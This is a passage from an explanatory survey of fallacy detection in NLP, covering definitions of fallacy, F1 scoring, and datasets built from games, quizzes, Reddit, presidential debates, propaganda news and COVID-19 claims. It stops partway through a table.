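# Fallacy detection and classification in natural language processing: the datasets and how far classifiers trained on them carry over

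## What does a fallacy detection system have to do?

Fallacy detection is a task in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. A program reads a text, decides whether it contains a faulty argument, and names the kind of fault. Such arguments appear in political speeches, advertisements and propaganda, and they played a part in the Brexit referendum and the dispute over COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers train and test models on datasets, which are collections of texts in which people have marked the fallacies.

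Given the sentence "I met two aggressive dogs, so all dogs must be aggressive," a system giving a complete answer would report that the text contains a fallacy, that the fallacy is a hasty generalization (a conclusion drawn from too few cases), and that it takes up the whole sentence. The example comes from *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, or shared test set, that merges several earlier fallacy datasets.

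### What counts as a fallacy

An argument has a conclusion, the statement the speaker wants others to accept, and one or more premises, the statements meant to support it. In the dog example, the premise reports a meeting with two dogs, and the conclusion is the claim about all dogs. In real text, people often put the conclusion first, scatter the parts over several sentences, or leave one out. "Socrates is mortal because he is human" needs the unstated premise that all humans are mortal. If one person says that Socrates is immortal and another replies "But he is human!", the reply is an argument with an unstated conclusion, that Socrates is mortal. A program has to fill in such gaps before it can judge the reasoning.

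Philosophers have not settled on a definition of fallacy. The best-known candidate, from Charles Hamblin's 1970 book *Fallacies*, is an argument that "seems to be valid but is not so". An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Hamblin's definition sets three conditions: there is an argument, it is invalid, and it looks valid. Hamblin presented this as the nearly universal view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Fallacies*, it was much less widely accepted, and critics have since questioned all three conditions.

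Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy more simply, as an argument "where the premises do not entail the conclusion". They drop the requirement that the argument seem valid. This suits data labelling, because an argument that seems valid to one reader may not seem valid to another. The logician Ralph Johnson had objected to the requirement for the same reason.

Much depends on how strictly one reads the word "entail" in Helwe and colleagues' definition. They introduce the definition by saying that in a valid argument the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion, and that any other argument is a fallacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* gives this example: most Greeks eat olives, Socrates is a Greek, therefore Socrates eats olives. The premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Taken literally, the definition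 makes this a fallacy, along with weather forecasts, medical diagnoses and most everyday inferences. Philosophers call such arguments inductive and judge them strong or weak instead of valid or invalid. Hamblin's definition also makes a good inductive argument a fallacy if it looks valid.

A looser reading of "entail" repairs most of this. NLP researchers have long worked on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another, and their standard is an everyday one. In the wording that the US standards agency NIST used for its *7th Textual Entailment Challenge* (2011), a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Helwe and colleagues refer their readers to an earlier paper, *TINA* (2022), by Helwe, Coumes and colleagues, which turns this idea into probabilities. There, A entails B when all of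 the following hold, with θ a threshold of, say, 90%:

- P(B | A) > P(B)
- P(B | A) > θ
- P(not A | not B) > θ

Playing the lottery raises the chance of winning it, so the pair "I play" and "I win" satisfies the first line, but the chance stays tiny and the threshold on P(B | A) rules the pair out. The condition on P(not A | not B) excludes conclusions that were likely anyway. Washing one's hands on Monday slightly raises an already high chance of surviving the flu season, but far fewer than 90% of the people who die of flu will have skipped washing that Monday, so the entailment fails. The inference about Socrates clears the 90% threshold on P(B | A) if 95% of Greeks eat olives and misses it if "most" means 60%, so under this definition, whether the argument is a fallacy depends partly on how many Greeks eat olives.

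Loosening the standard doesn't help detect fallacies in which the conclusion does follow from the premises. Circular reasoning is the clearest case. It is one of MAFALDA's 23 fallacy types, and its template includes "C because C", even though C entails C. The conclusion also follows in a false dilemma such as "You're either with us or against us". If those are the only two options, anyone who is not with us is against us, so the error is in the premise that no other options exist. But the annotation guidelines state that a false premise does not make an argument fallacious. Their example is the inference that Biden loves Trump because all Americans do, which is not fallacious because the conclusion would follow if the premise were true.

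The guidelines do not follow this. They accept as valid the argument that people should wear masks on public transport during a pandemic because they could otherwise get infected. They reject the argument that people should wear tin foil hats as protection against mind control, because the hats do not provide it. Both arguments recommend wearing something to prevent a harm, and the main difference is that only one of the claims about prevention is true. Annotators who apply the definition are therefore also judging facts, and a system needs factual knowledge as well as logic to match their labels.

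Other definitions are wider. The philosopher Douglas Walton defines a fallacy as something that at least purports to be an argument, seems to meet some standard of correctness but doesn't, and hinders the goal of the dialogue. The pragma-dialectical school of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst counts every breach of the rules of a reasonable discussion as a fallacy, even if nobody has made an argument.

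What a fallacy detector has to flag depends on this choice, so two detectors can have quite different tasks. Helwe and colleagues exclude a bare insult, a slogan such as "America first!" and a plain falsehood such as "Paris is the capital of England", because none of them is an argument. They do count "You are stupid, therefore what you say can't be true". *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli, 2025) starts from Hamblin's definition, but its dataset of Italian tweets, FAINA, has labels for slogans and for "loaded language", meaning emotionally charged wording. The loaded-language passages average 2.5 tokens (words or punctuation marks), which leaves little room for a premise and a conclusion.

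### Four forms of the task

Researchers also differ in how much of the full answer they ask a system for. The table gives an example of each form. The climate tax post is invented, and the other texts come from MAFALDA.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "Some people wear tin foil hats because they are afraid of mind control." | No fallacy: the sentence describes bad reasoning without arguing for anything |
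| Classification | "Millions of people believe in astrology, so it must be true", plus a list of fallacy types and the information that one of them applies | Ad populum (appeal to popularity) |
| Marking the span | A Reddit thread titled "Can I get into finance with a Law degree?" and a post that ends "This is law school arrogance at its finest. Why not a brain surgeon?" | The closing sentences, with the label appeal to ridicule |
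| Marking overlapping spans | "Either we scrap this insane climate tax or every family in Italy goes bankrupt." | Whole sentence: false dilemma. "insane": loaded language. "every family in Italy goes bankrupt": slippery slope |

Classification on its own gives the system a large piece of information, which is that the text contains a fallacy. A classifier with no "no fallacy" label will assign a fallacy to any text, including a sound argument that resembles a bad one.

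A span is the stretch of text that contains the fallacy, and datasets mark it in different units. Helwe and colleagues define it as the smallest run of consecutive sentences that covers the premises and the conclusion, though a premise can be left out if a pronoun inside the span refers to it. The title of the Reddit thread is therefore not part of the answer, because "This" refers to it. Ramponi and colleagues mark tokens, so a span can be a single word.

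When a text has several labels, datasets differ in whether a system must find all of them or only one. In FAINA, a tweet with three labelled spans contains three fallacies, and a system should find them all. In MAFALDA, the labels attached to a span are normally alternatives. For example, someone who argues that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one may be committing false causality or causal oversimplification, and either answer earns full credit. The alternatives may include "no fallacy", in which case a system is not penalised for leaving the span unlabelled. Careful annotators often disagree, and both schemes allow for this. FAINA keeps two annotators' versions and averages the system's scores against the two.

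A score for "fallacy detection" means little unless one knows which version of the task produced it. Ramponi and colleagues tested one Italian language model, AlBERTo, on every version and reported F1, a score that reaches 100 only when a system finds every fallacy and raises no false alarms. AlBERTo scored 76.8 when it had to name which of three broad categories of fallacy a tweet contained, and 44.3 when it had to name which of the 20 detailed types. When it also had to mark the spans, it scored 53.3 with the broad categories and 33.3 with the detailed types.

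### How a model comes to do it

In supervised training, people label texts, and a program adjusts its internal parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test it on labelled texts that they kept out of training. They now usually start with a model that has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and continue its training on the fallacy data, which is called fine-tuning.

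Many fallacy classifiers are encoders like BERT, which convert a text into numbers that represent its content. BERT was first trained to guess hidden words and judge whether one sentence followed another. To classify fallacies, researchers add a small output layer that scores each fallacy type. To mark spans, the layer instead tags each token as the beginning of a fallacy, the inside of one, or neither. One tag per token cannot represent two fallacies that share a word, so Ramponi and colleagues used a separate output layer for each of their 20 types and each of their two annotators, 40 in all.

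T5 takes text as input and writes text as output. To classify a fallacy, it receives an instruction, the list of permitted fallacy types and the passage, and writes the name of a type. Because the labels are ordinary words in the input, one T5 model can train on several datasets with different label sets at once.

Zero-shot prompting uses no labelled examples. A researcher gives a large language model the text to judge and a list of fallacy types, often with definitions, and relies on what the model learned in its general training. Given the argument that a phone once lost in the living room will always be there when it is lost, GPT-3.5 replied that this was a hasty generalization. Prompting can also take several rounds. In *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested a multi-round scheme that follows Helwe and colleagues' definition exactly. The model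 extracts the premises and conclusion, checks whether the premises entail the conclusion, then names the fallacy. This scheme had the worst average rank of the seven they tested, which gives little support for using the definition as a procedure.

### Familiar and unfamiliar texts

Researchers usually split one dataset at random, train on the larger part and test on the rest. The test texts are then in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source and have the same kinds of labels as the training texts. Out-of-distribution test texts differ from the training texts in genre, topic or labels.

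Genre is the kind of text, and topic is what the text is about. A tweet and a newspaper article about climate change differ in genre, while two newspaper articles, one about climate change and one about COVID-19, differ in topic. A classifier could handle a change in one and fail on a change in the other. Genre matters because people write differently in different places. *SLURG* (2025), a study of synthetic online fallacies, contrasts the vocabulary and conversational style of social media users with the formal language of politicians and news reporters, which most fallacy datasets draw on.

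Pan and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test by training T5 on answers from a learning game about fallacies, examples from educational websites, US presidential debates and propaganda news, and then giving it Reddit comments. Differences in labels limit such tests, because a model can only name types that it has learned. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) started from LOGIC, a dataset with 13 types, and used a Reddit dataset with eight types as one of its further test sets, but kept only five of the eight. The researchers dropped appeals to nature, tradition and worse problems because LOGIC has no counterpart for them, and kept slippery slope only because it fitted two of the patterns they had generated for hasty generalization. Tests across datasets therefore often cover only the fallacy types that the datasets share.

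### Keeping score

Suppose a test set contains 100 texts, 90 of them loaded language and 10 of them strawman, the fallacy of attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view. A useless model that always answers "loaded language" would be 90% accurate.

Calculating F1 separately for each type of fallacy exposes a useless model more clearly than accuracy does. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's answers of a given type that are correct, with recall, the share of the true cases of that type that the model finds: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For loaded language, the useless model has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.95. It finds no strawman cases, so its F1 for that type is 0. Macro F1 is the average of these two scores, about 0.47. Micro F1 pools the answers for all types before calculating, and here it is 0.90, the same as accuracy. Micro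 F1 and accuracy are always equal when every text has exactly one label and the model gives exactly one answer.

Compare a model that recognizes five of the ten strawmen but also mistakes ten loaded-language texts for strawmen.

| | Always "loaded language" | Finds half the strawmen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and micro F1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| F1 for loaded language | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| F1 for strawman | 0 | 0.40 |
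| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

The second model has lower accuracy but much higher macro F1. The imbalance in the example is mild compared with real data. FAINA has 2,484 spans of loaded language and 109 of strawman, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Pan and colleagues report macro F1. FadeIT, a competition on Italian social media posts with the same 20 types as FAINA, ranks its entrants by micro F1, so a system could place well while being poor at the rare types. Macro F1 is less reliable when a type is very rare. MAFALDA's 200 labelled texts contain a single appeal to pity, and in an average over 23 types, one right or wrong answer on that passage can change the score by about four points out of 100.

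Span scores also give partial credit. If the correct span is two sentences long and a system marks only one of them, with the right type, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. FadeIT measures the overlap in tokens and gives half credit when the system predicts the parent category of the correct type in FAINA's hierarchy of fallacies.

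## What is in the datasets built from games, quizzes and online discussions?

Any one type of fallacy is rare in ordinary text, so researchers can't easily collect a few thousand examples just by reading. Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) found in *Before Name-calling* that ad hominem arguments, which attack the person instead of the argument, made up 0.2% of about two million posts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Some researchers therefore get people to write fallacies, some copy them from teaching materials, and others follow clues that forum users and moderators have left in real discussions.

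### Fallacies written on request

*Argotario* (Habernal, Hannemann and colleagues, 2017) is an online game that teaches players to spot fallacies and collects data while they play. It is built around Hamblin's idea that a fallacy seems valid. A player receives a controversial topic and a type of fallacy, and writes an argument of that type that should pass for a sound one. Other players try to name the type. The five types are ad hominem, appeal to emotion, red herring (changing the subject), hasty generalization and irrelevant authority. The researchers chose these types after pilot studies, looking for ones that people commonly use and can tell apart. Players can also write a non-fallacious argument, or guess that an argument is not fallacious.

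The fallacy type that a player was told to write counts as only one vote on the answer's label. Four other players have to vote before a statistical program estimates the correct type. Each label applies to an answer together with its question. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (Alhindi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player who was asked whether anyone has been on the moon and answered, "The moon is so far away, we should focus on our society." This answer is labelled red herring.

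The original paper reports about 1,160 arguments from unpaid players and from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers had to score 20 points in the game to be paid. Two workers were seldom free at the same moment, so the researchers added a simple bot as an opponent. It answered with a stored fallacy on the same topic, regardless of what the worker had just written, so some of the "dialogues" have only one human participant.

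A German version followed a year later. Habernal, Pauli and Gurevych (2018), in *Adapting Serious Game for Fallacious Argumentation to German*, could not just translate the topics, since homeschooling and the death penalty, which divide Americans, are barely debated in Germany. They drew up 30 German topics, paid writers for 90 starter arguments, and advertised the game for five weeks in spring 2017. In that time players wrote 296 arguments, averaging 18 words. One of them, a hasty generalization about doping in sport, reads in translation, "As all athletes dope anyway, the prohibition has no effects." With the starter arguments and those from pilot tests, the dataset has 430 arguments, 123 of them non-fallacious. The researchers relabelled all of them by hand and found that 67 of the 296 players' arguments were not of the type the game had asked for. Players had the most trouble with red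 herrings.

*CoCoLoFa* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) applies the same idea to news comments, on a larger scale and with a language model's help. For this dataset, 143 Mechanical Turk workers wrote 7,706 comments on 648 articles from the news site Global Voices. A worker reads an article, answers three multiple-choice questions about it, and receives either one of eight fallacy types with a short definition or an instruction to comment without a fallacy. After drafting a comment, the worker presses a button to get advice from GPT-4 on developing the fallacy, along with an example. The interface blocks copying and pasting. Workers asked for advice about 1.4 times per comment and followed it completely in only 3% of comments, so the text is mostly their own, at least in wording. One idea for a comment in the paper, "Abortion legalization leads to normalization of killing", is a slippery slope,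 which claims that a first step will lead to disaster.

Labels apply to whole comments, 3,130 of which are non-fallacious. Each label is what the writer was assigned to write, with no vote afterwards. Two linguists who reviewed 237 comments sometimes named a different fallacy from the assigned one, and they judged 12 comments to be valid arguments that only resembled fallacies. The instructions to GPT-4 probably contributed to these disagreements, because they asked for the fallacy to be "as subtle as possible".

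Some later work uses more machine-written text, or chooses fallacies for purposes other than training a classifier. *SLURG* explores whether synthetic comments can substitute for real online argument. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) presents LoFa, a benchmark for how well language models withstand fallacious arguments. Its ten fallacy types, such as straw man, equivocation (using a word in two senses) and circular reasoning, were chosen partly because they suit persuasive attacks on a model. The selection for Argotario instead favoured types that people commonly use and can tell apart.

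### Examples copied from quizzes

LOGIC has the tidiest texts of these datasets. Jin, Lalwani and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Fallacy Detection*, took its examples from materials that teach students to recognise fallacies or test whether they can. Most come from three quiz sites, Quizziz, study.com and ProProfs. A keyword search for words such as "logic" and "fallacy" returned 52,000 items, but many were unusable because they asked about logic circuits, pure mathematics or the definition of a fallacy. Automatic rules and the removal of duplicates cut the total to 7,389, and a manual check left about 1,700. The researchers collected about 600 more by hand from other websites.

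The published dataset has 2,449 examples in 13 types. Each example is a short statement or dialogue with one label for the whole text. "Everyone should like coffee: 95% of teachers do!" is an example of ad populum. Faulty generalization is the largest type, with 18% of the examples, and equivocation is the smallest, with 2%. Several types combine fallacies that textbooks keep apart.

LOGIC contains no sound arguments, so a classifier trained on it alone has no "no fallacy" label to give.

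Quiz authors write for students who must be able to find the answer, so the syntax is simple and the argument easy to see. *Beyond Logical Forms* used LOGIC as the source for its fallacy patterns for this reason. Even so, a quiz item can have more than one fallacy. In one item, the speaker complains that drivers in Richmond are terrible and asks why everyone in a big city drives like that. The official answer is ad hominem, but the best classifier that Jin and colleagues trained predicted faulty generalization, which they counted as "incorrect but reasonable".

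### Comments found in real discussions

Forum posts are written by people who are actually trying to win an argument, but someone has to find the fallacies in them. Habernal and colleagues relied on the moderators of Change My View, a Reddit forum, who delete comments that break its rule against rudeness and hostility. With Reddit's cooperation, the researchers obtained the whole forum, including the deleted comments, and counted each comment deleted for rudeness as an ad hominem, which gave them 3,866 ad hominems.

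To train a classifier, the researchers also needed comments without ad hominem attacks. They took these from comments that had broken some other rule and from comments that had won a "delta", the award a poster gives to someone who has changed their mind. They paired each ad hominem with the most similar of these comments, adjusted for length, so that a classifier could not succeed by recognizing the topic. The set has 7,242 comments, half of them ad hominem. To study what provokes an attack, the researchers also built a set of 2,582 short threads, each with the three comments leading up to an ad hominem or a delta.

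A moderator who deletes a comment for rudeness, though, is judging manners rather than reasoning. The researchers had Mechanical Turk workers mark the words that made 400 of the comments ad hominem. Vulgar insults were the largest group, at 31%. Others included condescension, accusations of trolling, and remarks such as "Reading comprehension is your friend". The pragma-dialectical theory, which the researchers invoke, counts such hostility as a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues exclude bare insults, so much of this corpus might not qualify for MAFALDA. The negative examples are labelled only as "not ad hominem", and a comment removed for some other offence may well contain a different fallacy.

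Tweets have also been used to build datasets. Ramponi and colleagues list a 2021 dataset by Sheng and colleagues with 2,400 hand-labelled pairs of a post and a reply, on topics such as veganism and remote work. For FAINA, Ramponi and colleagues picked from the tweets with the most likes and retweets.

Moderators don't flag fallacies other than insults, so Sahai, Balalau and Horincar (2021), in *Breaking Down the Invisible Wall of Informal Fallacies in Online Discussions*, relied on other Reddit users, who often reply with the name of the fallacy when they think someone has argued badly. The researchers searched a year of comments for these names, including the Latin ones, and found 105,000 mentions. Many came from forums for debating religion, abortion, vaccines and veganism.

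The search gave candidates, which people then had to check:

- The researchers started with 32 types that users had mentioned more than 400 times, and read a sample of 20 accusations for each. They dropped types that users misunderstood, or where more than 60% of the accused comments were innocent. They also left out ad hominem, which the Change My View corpus already covered.
- Eight types survived: appeals to authority, majority, nature, tradition and worse problems, false dilemma, hasty generalization and slippery slope.
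- Two Mechanical Turk workers looked at each accused comment and decided whether it committed the one fallacy in question. If so, they marked the words. They also had to answer a question that proved their understanding, such as naming an option that a false dilemma had left out.
- An expert cast the deciding vote when the two disagreed.

The dataset contains 1,708 fallacious comments, about 200 per type, and 1,650 in which annotators did not find the fallacy that a Reddit user had alleged. Annotators checked each comment for only one type, which is much easier than choosing from a long list, as annotators of propaganda news must do. But because they did not look for other fallacies, a comment labelled slippery slope may also contain a hasty generalization, and the 1,650 other comments may contain fallacies other than the one alleged.

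To make the ordinary comments more varied, the researchers added 6,400 that no annotator had checked. They reasoned that a user who had once correctly pointed out a fallacy would probably do so again, so if that user replied to a comment without naming a fallacy, the comment probably contained none. This is plausible, but people let bad arguments pass for many reasons, and the researchers accept that some fallacies may have slipped in. The organisers of Touché 2026, a competition on computational argumentation, have since prepared their own version of the corpus.

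The method also limited which fallacies are in the data. A fallacy could be included only if a reader who knew its name objected to it, so fallacies that no reader noticed are missing. The comment also had to be under 1,000 characters to be short enough for the annotation task. Yeh and colleagues later used the same eight types for CoCoLoFa, so its categories also depend on which fallacies Reddit users could name in 2019 and 2020, even though its comments don't come from Reddit. When they had an expert label 500 real comments from the *New York Times* website, the expert found several types outside the eight, including ad hominem.

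For *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025), the researchers downloaded all 251,052 posts from one Reddit forum and kept 502 that two experts confirmed as logically flawed. The resulting dataset, SmartyPat-Bench, has 14 fallacy types, and a post can have several labels. Most of the posts are questions like "Why do meteors always land in craters?" This is presumably a joke based on the flaw (the craters are there because meteors landed there), not an attempt to persuade anyone. Although the examples are real posts, they are closer to quiz items than to the arguments that Sahai and colleagues collected. Because a question has no explicit conclusion, two of the researchers also rewrote the posts by hand into a standard logical form.

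### One dataset, several sizes

Reported sizes for what looks like the same dataset differ from paper to paper. The figures so far come from the original papers, and the table lists them beside later counts.

| Dataset | Original paper | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Argotario, English | About 1,160 arguments | 1,338, including 429 non-fallacious (Yeh and colleagues); 909 fallacies (Ramponi and colleagues); 880 (Alhindi and colleagues) |
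| Argotario, German | 430 arguments, including 123 non-fallacious | 335 fallacies (Ramponi and colleagues) |
| LOGIC | 2,449 examples | 2,405 (*Beyond Logical Forms*); about 4,500 (Alhindi and colleagues) |
| Change My View | 3,866 ad hominem comments; 7,242 comments in the balanced set | 3,622 fallacies (Ramponi and colleagues); 2,085 examples (Jin and colleagues) |
| Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues | 3,358 checked comments, including 1,650 non-fallacious | 1,708 fallacies (Ramponi and colleagues); 841 comments (*Beyond Logical Forms*) |

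Some of the differences arise only because people count different things. Ramponi and colleagues leave out Argotario's 429 non-fallacious texts, which reduces its total from 1,338 to 909.

Alhindi and colleagues report 4,500 examples for LOGIC, nearly twice the published size. Filtering would have made the dataset smaller, so they must have used a differently compiled version. Their scores on LOGIC are not strictly comparable with those in other papers.

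### What the origin does to the text

Yeh and colleagues measured four of the datasets in the same way:

| Dataset | Sentences per text | Tokens per text | Distinct words in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario | 1.6 | 19 | 3,730 |
| LOGIC | 1.9 | 31 | 7,624 |
| Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues | 3.0 | 57 | 15,814 |
| CoCoLoFa | 4.3 | 71 | 16,995 |

Game answers and quiz items are short. People also invented the comments in CoCoLoFa, but these are the longest of all because of the task's instructions. Workers had to write at least two sentences or ten words, and GPT-4 then encouraged them to develop the argument.

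By these figures, CoCoLoFa has nearly three times as much text as the Reddit corpus but only about 7% more distinct words, even though its articles span 21 topics. Real commenters use a wider range of words for the amount they write, perhaps because there are more of them and they weren't given a definition to work from.

A dataset's origin most clearly affects how much of each text is fallacious. In LOGIC, an example usually contains only the fallacy. In the Reddit corpus, the marked passage averages 21 tokens, well under half of a typical comment, and the rest may be concessions, facts or jokes. Real comments also combine faults. Habernal and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to sort 200 attacks from Change My View into the textbook kinds of ad hominem, such as accusing the opponent of hypocrisy or bias. Of these attacks, 41% were plain abuse, and the workers could not agree on most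 of the others, partly because longer comments mix several kinds of attack.

Comments taken from real discussions also depend on the thread around them. Sahai and colleagues give an example from a discussion of things humanity should have replaced by now. One user names the five-day work week. Another answers that a nine-to-five office job is a big step up from slavery and feudalism, and a third replies "fallacy of relative privation", another name for the appeal to worse problems. Taken alone, the second comment is a true remark about history. It is a fallacy only as a reply to someone who wants the working week to improve. Yeh and colleagues criticise the Reddit corpus for separating comments from their threads, but this is only partly fair because the corpus includes the discussion's title and the preceding comment.

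Both invented and real examples vary in how much they depend on context. One Argotario player's answer, "Yes, my husband has the same opinion", is an appeal to irrelevant authority only because the question was whether television is effective in building children's minds. In the German game, 63% of the arguments that players wrote against an opponent responded to what the opponent had said. Insults can usually be recognised without context, since workers who saw comments from Change My View on their own matched the moderators' decisions 88% of the time.

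The type of fallacy therefore matters as much as the source of the examples. Whether a text is a red herring or an appeal to worse problems depends on the question under discussion, so a dataset that leaves out the question leaves out part of the evidence. Quiz authors often write the question into the example. One LOGIC item reads: "Why are you worried about poverty? Look how many children we abort every day." The first sentence tells the reader what the other person was talking about, which people in real arguments rarely do.

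## What is in the datasets built from debates, news and pandemic misinformation?

The remaining large datasets consist of texts from US presidential debates, news articles, and widely shared claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judging these texts often requires information beyond the labelled words, such as an earlier turn of the debate, the rest of the article, or a fact only a specialist would know.

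### US presidential debates

The 2019 dataset ElecDeb60To16 contains televised debates between US presidential candidates from 1960 to 2016, with their claims and premises marked. Goffredo, Haddadan and colleagues (2022) added fallacy labels to 31 of these debates in *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates*. An expert first read the candidates' arguments to find the most frequent fallacies, and the researchers kept six types.

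| Type | Number | Example from the debates |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to emotion | 1,016 | "These terrorists are serious, they're deadly" |
| Appeal to authority | 234 | "Admiral Mullen suggests that Senator Obama's plan is dangerous for America" |
| Ad hominem | 188 | "You were totally out of control" |
| False cause | 69 | Almost 4,000 people have been killed in Chicago since Barack Obama became president |
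| Slogan | 64 | "Make America great again!" |
| Slippery slope | 57 | The Chinese Communists "don't want just Formosa; they want the world" |

Three of the types have subtypes, which bring the dataset to 14 labels. An ad hominem can be a general attack, a charge of bias, a charge of hypocrisy (tu quoque) or name-calling. An appeal to emotion can use fear, pity, loaded language or flag waving, which plays on a group's identity. An appeal to authority can cite an expert without further evidence, someone who is not an expert, or popular opinion.

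Three annotators with a background in computational linguistics marked the span of each fallacy. The researchers hid the candidates' names from them, although some slogans reveal the speaker. All three labelled nine sections of debate as a trial and then divided the rest, so most passages have labels from only one annotator.

Loaded language makes up 42% of the 1,628 fallacies. Half of the ad hominems come from the three 2016 debates between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a classifier trained on this corpus gets much of its training on ad hominems from one unusually personal contest. The labels are also broad. "Such a nasty woman!" counts as an ad hominem here, while Helwe and colleagues would exclude it as a bare insult. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses the debates to generate tutoring dialogues but leaves out flag waving,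 on the grounds that appeals to patriotism are too subjective to discuss with objective evidence.

*Argument-based Detection and Classification of Fallacies in Political Debates* (Goffredo, Chaves Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) added the 2020 debates between Trump and Joe Biden to the dataset and renamed it ElecDeb60to20. Two annotators found 232 fallacies in the new debates, including 147 appeals to emotion, 62 ad hominems and no false causes. This version uses only the six main types and has one tag per token.

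For their experiments, Goffredo and colleagues kept only the sentence containing each fallacy and the sentences just before and after it. By their token counts, about 34% of this text lies inside a fallacy. Whole debates contain a much larger share of non-fallacious text, so they would test a detector more realistically. In principle, the dataset allows such a test, because everything the annotators left unmarked counts as non-fallacious.

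Those three sentences may also leave out what a human reader needs. One fallacy from 2016, labelled false authority, reads, "I don't think General Douglas MacArthur would like that too much." From this sentence alone, a reader can't tell that Trump was objecting to Clinton's having published her plan for fighting the Islamic State on her website. In 2004, George W. Bush said that his opponent, John Kerry, had voted to authorise the use of force in Iraq and now called it the wrong war. The annotators labelled this tu quoque, but whether it evades or answers Kerry's argument depends on what Kerry had just said.

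The system in *Who Argues What?* (2026) marks arguments in debates one speaker's turn at a time. It did worse on every measure when given several turns at once, though the researchers acknowledge that the one-turn limit makes it harder to detect cross-talk and references between speakers. Other researchers have tried ways of adding context. *Leveraging Context for Multimodal Fallacy Classification in Political Debates* (Pittiglio, 2025) does so with a version of the debates that includes audio.

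### Propaganda in news articles

The corpus in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) is larger than any of the debate corpora. It contains 451 articles from 48 news outlets, about 350,000 tokens, with 7,485 marked fragments. Earlier researchers had usually labelled every article from a propagandistic outlet as propaganda, which is unreliable because such outlets also publish objective articles to gain credibility, and respected outlets sometimes push an agenda. Da San Martino and colleagues therefore marked the exact words in which a writer uses one of 18 propaganda techniques.

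Professional annotators from the company A Data Pro labelled the articles in 395 hours. Crowd workers were not used because, in preliminary experiments, ordinary annotators tended not to recognise propaganda that agreed with their own beliefs. Two annotators labelled each article separately, then met with a third person to agree on a final version.

The 18 techniques include several familiar fallacies, such as straw man, red herring, appeal to authority and the black-and-white fallacy (another name for false dilemma). Others are ways of persuading that may involve no argument:

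- loaded language, such as "a worldwide storm of outrage"
- name-calling, such as dismissing protesters as "lefties"
- repetition
- doubt, meaning an attack on someone's credibility
- thought-terminating clichés, stock phrases such as "it is what it is" that discourage further discussion.

Loaded language (2,547 fragments) and name-calling (1,294) make up just over half of the corpus. It has only 15 straw men and 17 bandwagon appeals, which urge people to do what everyone else is doing. The common techniques also tend to be short. Loaded language averages 24 characters per fragment, while an appeal to authority averages 131. A system could therefore find most of the fragments by picking out emotive words, with little ability to analyse arguments.

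When Alhindi and colleagues turned this corpus into training data for fallacies, they dropped repetition, because it contains no fallacious argument, and two techniques that were too rare. They split the articles into sentences, gave any sentence with several fragments the label of the longest, and discarded fragments that ran across sentences. This left 5,176 examples of 15 types.

Unmarked text serves as the non-fallacious examples. There are 35 marked fragments for every 100 sentences, but some sentences contain several, and Alhindi and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the data has no fallacy. The unmarked sentences come mostly from the same partisan sources as the marked ones. Of the 451 articles, 372 come from 13 outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates as propagandistic, and three of these, Freedom Outpost, Frontpage Magazine and shtfplan.com, supply more than half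 of the corpus. A classifier may learn these outlets' house style along with the techniques.

Da San Martino and colleagues chose techniques that an annotator could judge from the article itself. They left out card stacking, the selective presentation of facts, because recognising it would mean comparing the article with other sources.

A fragment can be hard to understand without the article it came from. One example of a thought-terminating cliché reads, "I do not really see any problems there. Marx is the President." Another fragment from the same article mentions a cardinal's office and the blessing of gay unions, which shows that this is Cardinal Reinhard Marx, who headed the German bishops' conference, not Karl Marx. In a straw man from a different article, the writer claims that someone called Allen, who advised readers to take a report seriously "but with a large grain of salt", really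 meant that they shouldn't believe it. A reader needs to know what else Allen wrote to decide whether this distorts his view.

Alhindi and colleagues had the same problem with their single sentences. An expert reviewed 70 examples that their model had misclassified and had to read beyond the sentence to label some of them.

### Claims about COVID-19

Selective use of evidence, which Da San Martino and colleagues left out, is one of the most common faults in the COVID-19 corpus from *Developing Fake News Immunity* (Musi, Aloumpi and colleagues, 2022). Musi and colleagues collected all 1,135 claims about the disease that five English-language fact-checking organisations had checked between January and June 2020. Of these, 72% came from social media and the rest from news outlets, blogs and government sources.

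The fact-checkers had rated 105 of the claims as reliable and 504 as complete fakery. The other 526 mixed truth and falsehood, and only these received fallacy labels. Musi and colleagues were interested in these mixed claims because a rating such as "half true" doesn't explain what is wrong. For example, the fact-checkers gave the rating "incorrect" to a claim, circulated on Facebook, that the flu shot causes false positives on COVID-19 tests. The label post hoc adds the reason, that a positive test after a flu shot does not prove that the shot caused it.

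To choose the types, an expert read 40 fact-checks about climate change and noted which fallacies the reviewers had objected to. Musi and colleagues deliberately used a different topic to see whether the list would carry over to the pandemic. It has ten types in four groups:

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Missing support | Evading the burden of proof (offering no evidence) |
| Diversion | Straw man, false authority, red herring, cherry picking |
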